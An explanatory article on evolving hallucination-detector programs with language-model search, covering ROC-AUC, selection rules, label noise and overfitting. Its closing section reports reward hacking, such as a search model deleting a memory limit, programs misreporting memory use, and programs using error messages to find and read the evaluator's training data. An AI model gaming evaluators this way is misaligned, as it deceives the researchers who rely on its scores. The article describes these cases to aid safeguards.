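# Using language models to evolve hallucination detectors: what the search finds and how well it transfers

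## What is a hallucination detector, and why have a language model design one?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of this text is false but reads as plausible, which is usually called hallucination. *LLM-Check*, by Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, describes it as fallacious or fabricated output that often looks tenable at a glance. A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores a statement, with higher scores meant for statements that are more likely to be false. So far, researchers have designed most detectors by hand, many of them as short formulas over numbers that a language model computes anyway.

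Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used language models to design detectors in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. A search model such as Claude Opus 4.5 writes small Python scoring programs, software tests each one on labelled claims, and the search model receives some of the better programs before it writes more. The study came out in April 2026 and again that July in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its best programs beat the best hand-made formula on average across nine datasets, eight of which the search had never used.

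### Checking a claim without looking it up

A paragraph can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so fact-checkers split text into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact that a reader can judge true or false without the surrounding text. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) assembled the benchmark that the central study uses in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. From a list of facts about the musician Moby, they kept "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall" and removed "He rose to international fame" because nothing in the second sentence identifies "he". In this benchmark, any false claim counts as a hallucination, whether a person, a template or a language model wrote it.

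The usual way to check a claim is to retrieve documents and ask a language model whether they support it. This is slow, and it fails when the search returns the wrong pages or no good page exists. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured about 950 milliseconds per claim for a retrieval pipeline and about 30 for the simplest formula that needs no retrieval, both with an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor. The pipeline was more accurate, however. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 77.7 across the nine datasets, against 71.6 for the simple formula, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Methods without retrieval also depend on what the model learned in training, and in the same experiments the simplest ones failed on the most obscure people and things.

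Retrieval-free formulas of this kind belong to a field called uncertainty quantification. They assume, as Seleznyov and colleagues state openly, that a model has measurable uncertainty and that this uncertainty is high where its statements are false. This assumption can fail in both directions. A model that has learned a popular misconception will give it a high probability, and the detector will miss it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) covers the opposite case, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming an animal that lives in the desert. If a model splits its probability evenly over N correct answers, each one gets 1/N and looks doubtful, even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

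### What one pass through the model exposes

To score a claim, software feeds the claim's tokens to a scored model, which is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the central study. The scored model need not have written the claim. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the software records the probability of the token that actually comes next. The natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, which is 0 for a token the model gave 100%, −0.7 for 50%, and −4.6 for 1%.

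Entropy describes the whole distribution at a position, whichever token follows. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) gives the standard formula, with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

The same pass also produces attention maps and hidden states. An attention map is a table in which each row shows how one token's attention is divided among itself and the earlier tokens. Every layer of the model has many of these maps, one per "attention head". Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A commercial service that returns only text exposes none of this, so detectors that use this data need a model whose internals are open, though it can be a different model from the one that wrote the claim.

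Three of the standard hand-made detectors use nothing but probabilities. For a claim of n tokens:

Sequence Probability = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity = exp(Sequence Probability / n)

Mean token entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

The minus sign in the first formula turns a low probability into a high score. Some papers use one minus the probability instead, which puts claims in the same order.

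Take the false claim "Oslo is in Sweden", without its full stop, and some invented numbers:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.01 | −4.6 | 6.0 |
| is | 0.50 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| in | 0.40 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sweden | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.4 |

For the last entropy, we assume the model gave Norway 90%, Sweden 5% and Europe 5%. Sequence Probability is 4.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 3.0 = 9.2. Perplexity is exp(9.2 / 4), or about 10. Mean token entropy is 9.8 / 4 = 2.45.

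Replacing Sweden with Norway lowers Sequence Probability to 6.3 and perplexity to 4.9, as it should. Mean token entropy stays at exactly 2.45, because the entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it, and those have not changed. This probably explains why Sequence Probability scores 95.8 on Cities, one of the benchmark's datasets, while mean token entropy scores 56.8. Cities consists of sentences of the form "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", half of them with the wrong country.

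The example shows weaknesses in Sequence Probability too. Half of the false claim's score comes from the word "Oslo", which is improbable only because a sentence can begin in so many ways. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that raw probabilities mix doubt about the truth with doubt about wording and about which fact to mention. The score also rises with length. A true claim of twelve tokens at 40% each would score 11.0, worse than the false claim about Oslo, although its perplexity would be only 2.5. Perplexity removes the effect of length, but it also dilutes the effect of a single wrong word in a long sentence.

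Two other baselines use the attention maps. Attention Score, from Sriramanan and colleagues, averages the logarithm of the attention that each token pays to itself and treats higher values as a sign of hallucination. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAUQ, which picks the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token and combines its attention weights with the token probabilities. RAUQ is based on the observation that this attention tends to drop where the model makes errors.

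### Measuring a detector with ROC-AUC

The 0-to-100 scale above is ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a random false claim gets a higher score than a random true one. Suppose a detector scores three false claims 9, 7 and 4, and three true claims 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each false claim with each true one gives nine pairs. The false claims at 9 and 7 outscore all three true ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The false claim at 4 outscores the true claims at 3 and 2 but not the one at 6, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the ROC-AUC is 88.9. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

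ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing, and it does not provide a cut-off between "accept" and "flag". Mixing claims from different subjects can lower it. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Score on wrong answers about multiplication, the dates of historical events and word counts. On the largest errors, its ROC-AUC was 86, 75 and 65 on the separate subjects, but only 60 when they pooled all three, because typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The central study computes a ROC-AUC for each dataset and averages the nine results, so a detector can do well even if no single cut-off would work for all nine.

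### Fresh samples and unseen datasets

A search that tries many programs and keeps the best will overestimate how good that program is if it uses the same claims to choose the program and to score it. Suppose a thousand programs all have a true ROC-AUC of 70, and luck in the sample moves each measured value independently by about one point. The best measured value will be around 73, even though that program is no better than the rest. Real candidates resemble one another, so luck affects their scores in similar ways and the best score is inflated by less, but it is still inflated.

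The standard remedy is to divide the labelled data. The central study does this with claims from PopQA, a collection of questions about famous and obscure entities. Vazhentsev and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer the questions and then turned each question and answer into a claim. The training split is the search dataset, and the search ranks each program by its ROC-AUC on that split, which is called its fitness. After the runs finish, results on the validation split guide the choice of a shortlist. The test split should play no part in any choice, so that the final measurement is unbiased.

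The PopQA test split is fairly demanding because it shares no entities or question templates with the training split. But both splits come from the same source. The same model answered the questions, and the same procedure produced the wording and labels, so a program could do well on the test by exploiting quirks of that procedure. An unseen dataset, which researchers call out-of-distribution, comes from another source and played no part in the search, so its claims may differ in author, subject, language or style. Even Sequence Probability, a formula that isn't fitted to any data, drops from 78.2 on PopQA to 53.5, barely above guessing, on X-Fact, a set of claims in 25 languages.

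### Why automate the design, and why programs?

The table gives ROC-AUC for the five hand-made detectors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the scored model. The dataset columns and the first average come from the benchmark paper. Common Claims consists of statements that an early GPT-3 model wrote.

| Detector | PopQA | Common Claims | Cities | X-Fact | Average of nine, Vazhentsev and colleagues | Average of nine, Seleznyov and colleagues |
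|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Probability | 78.2 | 65.0 | 95.8 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 68.7 |
| Perplexity | 73.3 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 57.6 | 68.6 | 64.2 |
| Mean token entropy | 65.9 | 69.0 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 59.9 |
| RAUQ | 65.6 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| Attention Score | 49.7 | 42.8 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 |

The two papers' averages for nominally the same formula differ by one to six points, so scores can be compared safely only within one paper. Sequence Probability has the best average in both papers, but perplexity beats it by more than seven points on Common Claims, as does mean token entropy on X-Fact.

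The more elaborate formulas transfer poorly to new benchmarks. Attention Score was the best detector in one of its inventors' own tests, scoring 72.3 with its best layer, but its benchmark average here is no better than guessing. RAUQ beat 15 other methods across question answering, summarization and translation, but here it falls well short of plain Sequence Probability. Vashurin and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also changes with text length. Sequence Probability was among the best for answers of one or two characters, while methods that sample several answers and compare them were far ahead on the longest texts. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 methods on five models and found none that was reliable for every source of uncertainty.

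Seleznyov and colleagues argue for automating detector design because each of these formulas took experts time to invent, and each new task may need another. This is a good reason to make design less laborious, but a weaker reason to expect a single evolved detector to perform best on every task. A search that ranks programs on PopQA favors what works on PopQA, and only experiments can show whether the resulting detector works as well elsewhere.

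A detector can also be built automatically by training a neural network or a simpler model on the same labels, so that it learns its own weights over the hidden states. The advantage of a scoring program is that a person can read it. If the program favours short claims or ignores everything except the last few tokens, a person can see that in the code, change the line and run the test again. Its designers can also decide beforehand which inputs it may use. But even when each line is clear, the author of a program with dozens of weighted terms may be unable to explain why their sum works.

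The study calls its evolved detectors "unsupervised", but the term applies only to the finished program, which needs no labelled examples to score a new claim. The search that produced it used true-or-false labels for every candidate it ranked.

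## How does the search propose, change and select scoring programs?

Seleznyov and colleagues based the design of their search on earlier work on mathematics and algorithms and ran it on the framework of an earlier system, EvoTune.

### From FunSearch to EvoTune

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a researcher writes most of a program by hand and leaves one function for a language model to improve. One test problem was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one by one and have to go into as few bins as possible. The hand-written part puts each item into the bin with the highest priority. The language model writes the function that computes the priorities, and an evaluator packs a set of test items and counts the bins. The search started from a standard rule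 that puts each item into the fullest bin with enough room. On one benchmark, this rule used 5.4 percent more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while the function FunSearch found used 3.1 percent more than that bound.

FunSearch used a fast language model with fixed weights and took about a million samples to reach its results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw the model mainly as a source of varied, valid code that occasionally contained a good idea. Small improvements added up because the system kept good programs and used them in later prompts.

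They also listed three conditions under which FunSearch works best: a quick evaluator, a score that reflects partial improvement, and a self-contained piece of code to evolve. Detector design meets all three. Testing is quick because a program needs only numbers the scored model has already computed. ROC-AUC rises a little whenever a program puts a few more pairs of claims in the right order, and a scoring program is a single function.

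Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, whereas AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It used stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones, and needed only thousands of samples. Its prompts can include background documents and detailed test results, and it can optimize several scores at once. Optimizing extra scores often improved the main score, perhaps because programs that do well by different measures give the model more varied examples. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that AlphaEvolve is now generally available as a commercial product on Google Cloud.

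*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, a system that also trains the search model. EvoTune searches much like FunSearch, but after every 400 prompts it pauses to fine-tune the model on the programs found so far. It pairs a better and a worse output for the same prompt, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better one more likely. On bin packing with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the 50 best programs used 3.2 percent too many bins on new test problems, compared with 3.8 percent without fine-tuning.

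Seleznyov and colleagues chose EvoTune because its Docker packaging makes it easy to move between machines. They describe only its search phase, so the search model's weights do not change between rounds. EvoTune could not have fine-tuned the Claude models anyway, because Anthropic does not release their weights.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | EvoTune | Seleznyov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
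| What the model writes | One function | Changes to a whole file | One function | One scoring program |
| Earlier programs in each prompt | 2 | Several | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Programs generated | About 1 million | Thousands | About 22,400 a run | About 1,000 a run |
| Fine-tuning during the search | No | No | Yes | None described |

### One round of the search

A run needs a starting detector, a search dataset, a prompt and a search model. Most of the experiments start from Sequence Probability. The search dataset pairs each claim's label with the scored model's stored internal numbers for that claim, which can include hidden states, attention maps and logits (the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities). The scored model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes each claim once, before the search begins. Every candidate program uses these stored numbers, so testing a new one doesn't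 require running the model again.

The prompt describes the task, lists the inputs a program may use, gives design guidelines, and shows earlier programs with their fitness. One guideline was "Use up to 3 features", where a feature is an intermediate quantity that the program uses to compute its final score. gpt-oss-120B kept to this limit, but the Claude models did not. The prompt as described contains no labelled claims, so the search model receives each program's fitness (0.760 or 0.783, for example) but not which claims the program got wrong.

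In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
pool = [Sequence Probability, with its ROC-AUC on the search dataset]

for round i = 1 to 500:
    eligible = top p_i percent of the pool, ranked by ROC-AUC
    examples = 1 to 4 programs drawn at random from eligible,
               with probability proportional to exp(ROC-AUC / T)
    prompt   = task + available inputs + guidelines
               + examples with their ROC-AUC

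    do twice:
        program = search_model(prompt)
        scores  = program(stored internals), for every claim
        fitness = ROC-AUC of scores against the true/false labels
        add program and fitness to the pool
```

In the first round, the pool holds only the starting detector, so the search model's prompt contains a single example. Both new programs in a round come from the same prompt and differ only because the search model picks its tokens partly at random. Neither can build on the other until a later round. The search model's only information about earlier rounds is the handful of programs in its prompt, so a good idea has no further influence on the run if the selection step never again picks a program that uses it.

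Some programs will crash or run too long. In their own experiments, Surina and colleagues allowed each program 60 or 90 seconds, depending on the task, and 5 gigabytes of memory, and they stored only those that finished without errors. Seleznyov and colleagues do not give their limits.

### What "mutation" means here

Researchers in this field borrow terms from biology. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), for example, the language model "mutates" some of the better programs and the evaluator is the "fitness function". "Mutates" can mislead because it suggests small random changes, which is how older genetic programming worked. Its designers listed the permitted edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the software applied them at random. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that a good list is hard to write and depends on the problem.

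To mutate a detector, the search model reads one or more complete programs, with their scores, and writes a complete new one. It can adjust one constant, combine ideas from two programs (called crossover in biology), or ignore the examples and try something else. Because the model was trained on human-written code, its programs are far more likely to run and make sense than randomly edited ones.

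Here is Sequence Probability as a Python function, followed by an invented rewrite of the kind that a search model might propose:

```python
def score(logprobs):
    return -sum(logprobs)

def score(logprobs):
    n = len(logprobs)
    return -sum((i + 1) / n * lp for i, lp in enumerate(logprobs))
```

The second function gives later tokens more weight. In a claim of four tokens, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With the invented probabilities used earlier for "Oslo is in Sweden", the score drops from 9.2 to 5.2, and the share that comes from the uninformative first word "Oslo" drops from half to about a fifth. Replacing "Sweden" with "Norway" now lowers the score by more than half, from 5.2 to 2.3, compared with about a third, from 9.2 to 6.3, under the original function. The change should help if the word that makes a claim false usually comes late, and hurt if it usually comes early.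 The search tests whether it helps by running the program on the search dataset.

How strongly the prompt pushes for a real change can matter too. FunSearch relied on naming. Its prompt showed two functions, labelled v0 and v1 in order of score, and left an empty v2 for the model to complete. EvoTune's prompts for its own tasks explicitly ask for a function that beats both examples, and include the instruction "Prioritize creating novel solutions rather than making superficial tweaks." They also ask the model to work out what the higher-scoring example does better, which is one reason to show two programs with different scores. In FunSearch, two examples worked better than one, with diminishing returns after that, and Surina and colleagues saw no considerable gain from adding more.

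Seleznyov and colleagues also tried adding domain knowledge to the prompt. The resulting program scored 76.8 on the PopQA test split (95 percent confidence interval 75.5 to 78.0), compared with 78.7 (77.4 to 80.0) without the added knowledge. The intervals overlap slightly, so the drop could be due to chance, but the addition does not seem to have helped.

### Choosing which programs to show

If the prompt always showed the best program so far, the search could spend hundreds of rounds polishing one idea. If it showed programs at random, most of the examples would be poor. The study's selection rule is a compromise with two steps. The first step keeps the top p_i percent of the pool, where i is the round number. The second draws programs from this group at random, with higher scores more likely:

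probability of a program ∝ exp(score / T)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A program's probability of being drawn is its value of exp(score / T) divided by the sum of these values over all programs in the draw. T is the sampling temperature, and a lower T favors high scores more strongly.

Suppose three programs are eligible, with scores of 0.741, 0.760 and 0.783. The lowest and highest scores are realistic because, in one of the study's experiments, Sequence Probability scored 74.1 on the PopQA test split and an evolved detector scored 78.3. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so we can subtract 0.741 from each. At T = 0.02, the three weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.019 / 0.02) = 2.59 and exp(0.042 / 0.02) = 8.17. They add up to 11.75, so the chance of choosing the best program is 8.17 / 11.75, or about 69 percent. The temperatures in this table are illustrative because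 the paper does not give the real one.

| Program's score | T = 0.02 | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.741 | 9% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.760 | 22% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.783 | 69% | 37% | 34% |

Good detectors differ by only a few hundredths on this scale, so T has to be small for those differences to affect selection much. At T = 0.02, a program that scores 0.014 higher than another is twice as likely to be selected. At T = 1, selection is almost uniform.

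Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the same formula in FunSearch, which they called Boltzmann selection, but they varied the temperature. It started high, fell toward zero as programs accumulated, and then jumped back up, so the search repeatedly went from exploring broadly to choosing mostly the highest-scoring programs.

The first step, the cut to the top p_i percent, matters because many weak programs can together be more likely to be drawn than the best one. For example, in a pool with 500 programs at 0.700 and one at 0.783, the best program has 63 times the weight of any other at T = 0.02, but only an 11 percent chance of being picked in a single draw. If the search first keeps the top 10 percent, which is 50 programs, that chance rises to 56 percent. In EvoTune, the cut becomes stricter as the run goes on, so the search explores widely in early rounds and concentrates on the best programs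 in late ones. Seleznyov and colleagues write only that the procedure depends on the round number.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If nine near-copies of the 0.760 program are added to the three programs in the table, the best program's chance of being chosen at T = 0.02 falls from 69 to 23 percent. FunSearch and EvoTune guard against this by grouping programs with the same scores into clusters. They choose a cluster first and then one program from it, with a preference for shorter ones, so ten copies count about as much as one. Both systems also divide the pool into "islands", groups of programs that evolve separately, so that one successful idea does not take over the whole search. EvoTune used six. Seleznyov and colleagues mention neither clusters nor islands, and their published formula applies to individual candidates, with no preference for short programs. Their runs may still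 have used clusters and islands, since EvoTune's design includes both.

The search model has its own temperature, separate from T, which affects what it writes after the old programs have been chosen for the prompt. It works in the same way as T but on tokens. A higher value makes the model more likely to choose tokens other than the most probable one, so its programs vary more. Raising the model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 moved the resulting detector's score on the PopQA test split from 78.3 to 78.7. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so this is weak evidence that the extra variety helped.

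### The size and cost of the search

Most runs lasted 500 rounds, with two new programs in each, for a total of about 1,000 candidates. EvoTune originally used eight programs per prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues chose two because the models often wrote conceptually identical programs for the same prompt, even at a temperature of 1.0, and testing these wasted computing time. Smaller batches also allow more feedback, because 1,000 programs can be spread over 500 different prompts instead of 125.

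The team ran the search 20 times with gpt-oss-120B and 10 times with Claude models. If every run had gone the full length, they would have tested about 30,000 programs. They varied the prompt, the search model's temperature and the number of examples between runs to explore more kinds of program. This was sensible for finding good detectors, but it makes the runs harder to compare, because a difference between two runs may come from the settings, the search model or luck.

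One run took about 24 hours on two A100 GPUs, or just under three minutes a round. The GPUs both hosted gpt-oss-120B and tested the programs it wrote. The researchers capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, which limits a run to about 4 million output tokens, and most runs used a third to a half of that. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a run cost about $50 including input tokens, or roughly five cents per candidate, which a small research group could afford.

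After the runs, the researchers shortlisted programs by their performance on the PopQA validation split. For the Claude models, they took the three best programs from each run, 30 in total. The same rule did not work well for gpt-oss-120B because many of its top programs had nearly identical code, so the researchers picked 16 varied programs by hand from among the top scorers.

The paper describes the loop well enough for another group to build a similar search, but not to repeat these runs. It does not include the full prompts, the values of p_i and T, or the full code of any winning program, though it does describe what some of them compute. The missing code is unfortunate because one of the main arguments for evolving programs instead of training a neural network is that people can read the result.

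## What does the evaluation loop reward, and how can it mislead the search?

The search model's only evidence about truth is each earlier program's ROC-AUC on the PopQA training split. A change that raises this score is likely to survive, whether it helps the program detect truth or some other property that correlates with the labels. Which other properties correlate with the labels depends on how the claims and labels were made.

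### Where the labels come from

Vazhentsev and colleagues built and labeled the PopQA claims automatically, without a person judging each one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a question such as "What sport does Kwak Hee-ju play?", and a text-matching rule labeled the answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then rewrote the question and answer as a statement, "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis", which kept the answer's label. Another Llama model removed statements that did not make clear whom or what they were about, which cut the PopQA set from 6,974 claims to 5,494.

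The matching rule, In-Accuracy, counts an answer as right if it includes the reference answer. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, preferred it to an exact match because it tolerates differences in wording. For example, "He plays table tennis" passes when the reference is "table tennis". But the rule can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "association football" and no synonym is listed, "soccer" fails, and a true claim is labelled "false". "A poet or a painter" passes for someone who was only a poet. Rewriting an answer can add further errors, because the label belongs to the original answer while the detector scores the new sentence.

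The false claims in PopQA are mistakes that the scored model made itself, so they were usually fairly plausible to it. Fitness therefore rewards a program for separating the model's weak guesses from its firm knowledge. The false claims in Cities instead put a city in the wrong country, and the model would never have written most of them.

### What label errors would teach the search

Label errors do the most harm when they are related to something that a scoring program can measure. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that random errors add noise and can pull ROC-AUC toward 50, but do not favour any method. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction a of the claims labelled false are really true, a fraction b of those labelled true are really false, and the errors have nothing to do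 with the detector's scores. Then:

measured ROC-AUC = 50 + (1 − a − b) × (real ROC-AUC − 50)

If 5 percent of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true score of 80 would score 77, and one with a true score of 76 would score 73.4. The better detector still scores higher, so the search moves in the right direction.

Labelling errors that depend on answer length are more dangerous. Suppose length is unrelated to truth, but 10 percent of the claims labelled false are really true and have longer answers than any claim labelled true. A program that only counted tokens would then score 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. This is an extreme case, but the search would also favour programs that used a weaker form of the same bias. The PopQA test split would not reveal the problem, because its labels were produced by the same rule.

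Santilli and colleagues found this kind of bias in practice. They tested eight uncertainty methods with four models on four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed when they varied just the rule that decided which answers were correct. Baselines that measured only answer length did well under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models judged the answers.

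In the same study, four people checked each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the human verdicts, followed by a rule that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer. That rule is very close to In-Accuracy, so PopQA's labels are probably better than those of many older benchmarks. However, Santilli and colleagues warn that such a rule also accepts answers that list several candidates.

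### Shortcuts in the claims themselves

Even with perfect labels, the evaluation loop could reward the wrong thing, because PopQA claims resemble one another. All three examples in the prompt for rewriting answers as claims put the answer at the end, as in "The father of Sybilla of Normandy is Rollo of Normandy". The words before the answer come from the question, so any error is usually in the last few tokens. The search will therefore favour programs that give late tokens more weight, even though they could do badly on a claim with an early error, such as "Sweden's capital, Oslo, hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics".

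A program can also use the type of question to predict the label. Suppose Llama answers 60 percent of questions about sports correctly but only 10 percent of questions about fathers, and the dataset has equally many of each. A program that gave all father claims one score and all sport claims a lower one would reach a ROC-AUC of 77 without separating true claims from false ones within either type. It could do this without access to the text if the two types differ in length or in how predictable their fixed words are.

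Vazhentsev and colleagues kept question templates, as well as entities, apart between training and test, so a program that relied on recognizing claims about a person's father would lose that advantage on the test split. They also gave both splits a similar mix of famous and obscure entities. In the results of Seleznyov and colleagues, two of the detectors that Claude models evolved scored almost as well on the test split as on the training split. One fell from 84 to 83, and the other from 82 to 81. These detectors probably do not depend much on particular templates, but they could still depend on features that both splits share, such as the position of the answer.

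### The best score is partly luck

Some of that one-point drop may be selection luck, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The study's confidence intervals on the PopQA test split correspond to a standard error of about 0.7 points. With independent errors of that size, the best of a thousand equally good programs would score about 2.2 points too high. If the programs shared 90 percent of the error variance, the excess would be only about 0.7 points.

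Luck also affects the search while it is running. The claims never change, so a program that scored well by chance gets the same score when it is tested again. That score makes the program more likely to appear in later prompts, and its descendants can inherit the quirk that produced the score.

A standard bound limits how far luck can go. Seleznyov and colleagues do not give one, so the calculation here is ours. Take one program, fixed in advance, whose score is an average of n independent values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the measured average missing the real one by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With k programs, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

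ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For k = 1,000 programs, n = 5,000 claims and δ = 0.05, ln(40,000) is 10.6 and ε is 0.033. With 95 percent confidence, all 1,000 scores are within about 3.3 points of their true values. Testing ten times as many programs raises the bound only to about 3.6 points, because k appears inside a logarithm. The number of claims matters much more, and quadrupling it would halve the bound.

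The formula applies to averages such as accuracy, where each claim contributes one value. ROC-AUC compares pairs of claims, and each claim appears in many pairs, so it needs a different version of the formula, which replaces n with the number of claims in the smaller class. If the 5,000 claims were split evenly between true and false, n would be replaced by 2,500 and the 3.3 points would become 4.6.

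The bound also requires the programs to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. The search breaks this condition because each new program builds on scores from the same claims. As an artificial example, suppose a search tests 1,000 rules that are pure noise, such as whether a certain decimal place of a log-probability is odd. It reverses every rule that scores below 50, then adds all 1,000 together. If it does this on 5,000 claims, half of them false, we calculate that the sum would score about 69 on those claims, although its real ROC-AUC is 50. With 30 such rules, the sum would still score between 53 and 54. The real search has less opportunity to overfit this way because each prompt contains at most four earlier programs and their scores. Even so, the bound does not cover its training scores.

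The bound fits the validation split better, provided that nobody used that split during the runs, because the programs were already fixed when the researchers chose their shortlist. The ten Claude runs produced up to about 10,000 programs, so the relevant figure is 3.6 points, before the correction for ROC-AUC. If researchers then choose which detectors to report by their rank on the test data, the same kind of luck affects that choice too.

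The bound also doesn't cover unseen datasets. Testing on a million PopQA claims would give a very precise score for PopQA but leave performance on X-Fact just as uncertain. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with programs evolved for computer systems. One task was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment. When the evaluator used only one pattern of availability, the resulting programs did worse on other patterns. More varied test data reduced the problem.

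### Evaluators that programs have fooled

So far, the evaluator has measured what its designers specified. In other searches, programs have scored well by exploiting a loophole in the evaluator, a practice researchers call reward hacking.

Cheng and colleagues describe several cases. In one, the search was supposed to find a fast way to spread work evenly across the GPUs running a mixture-of-experts model, a language model made up partly of many smaller networks called experts. One candidate balanced the work very well by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In another task, a program cut the cost of sending data between clouds by 90 percent by leaving out some of the data. In a third, the search model deleted the variable that set the GPU memory limit, and its program caught the resulting error and kept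 running.

In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to evolve rules for deciding which objects to remove from a full cache. The code for each rule had to include a figure for how much memory it used to store metadata about each object. For several rules, including the best one, this figure was 16 bytes, but they used up to 40. The simulator relied on the stated figure, so it let these rules keep more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated their hit rates. After the researchers corrected the code by hand, the best rule still improved on a first-in, first-out rule by 1.2 to 13.7 percent, about as much as several hand-designed rules did.

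Other loopholes were just as simple. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a program was supposed to choose a fixed number of cache entries to keep, but the evaluator did not check how many it returned. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports a run in which a program created a new type of list with its own definition of length. The users had an AI reviewer that checked for likely loopholes before each run and caught many common ones, but others still appeared during the search.

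An exploit can take over the run, because the selection step uses its score like any other. If an exploit scores 0.95 and the best legitimate program scores 0.783, then at a sampling temperature of 0.02 the exploit is about 4,000 times as likely to be chosen as an example for the next prompt. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the paper's worst run on one of these tasks, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. One remedy, described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), is to have a separate AI agent read each program that passes the evaluation and keep suspected exploits out of later prompts.

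### Which of these failures could a scoring program repeat?

A scoring program takes numbers about a claim and returns one number, which rules out some but not all of the failures above.

| Failure elsewhere | Could a scoring program do the same? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting too little memory use (Dwivedula and colleagues) | No, because fitness uses nothing that a program reports about its own costs | None needed |
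| Leaving out part of the task (Cheng and colleagues) | Only if the evaluator ignores claims that have no valid score | Require a finite score for every claim |
| Changing a limit set by the evaluator (Cheng and colleagues) | Only if the program can alter the evaluator's code or memory | Run the program in a separate process |
| Satisfying the measure in an unintended way, as the load balancer did (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes, through length, question type or the position of the answer | Test on claims from other sources |

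The case in the second row could arise from an ordinary programming error. A program might divide by zero on some difficult claims and return "not a number". If the evaluator silently dropped those claims, it would compute that program's ROC-AUC on an easier set than it used for other programs.

A scoring program takes only numbers as input, but it is Python code, so it can also open files. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which programs were supposed to find an equation without access to the training data. One program crashed, and the error message revealed where the evaluator was stored. Later programs used this location to find and load the training file, then returned their results through further error messages. The researchers shortened the error messages, blocked programs that called file functions, and repeated the runs.

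A scoring program could in principle find the true-or-false labels in the same way. EvoTune's Docker container can separate a program from the rest of the machine, but not from labels stored inside the same container. Seleznyov and colleagues describe no checks for this, but their results give no sign that it happened. A program that had read the labels could score 100 on the training split, and the detectors described above scored 84 and 82.

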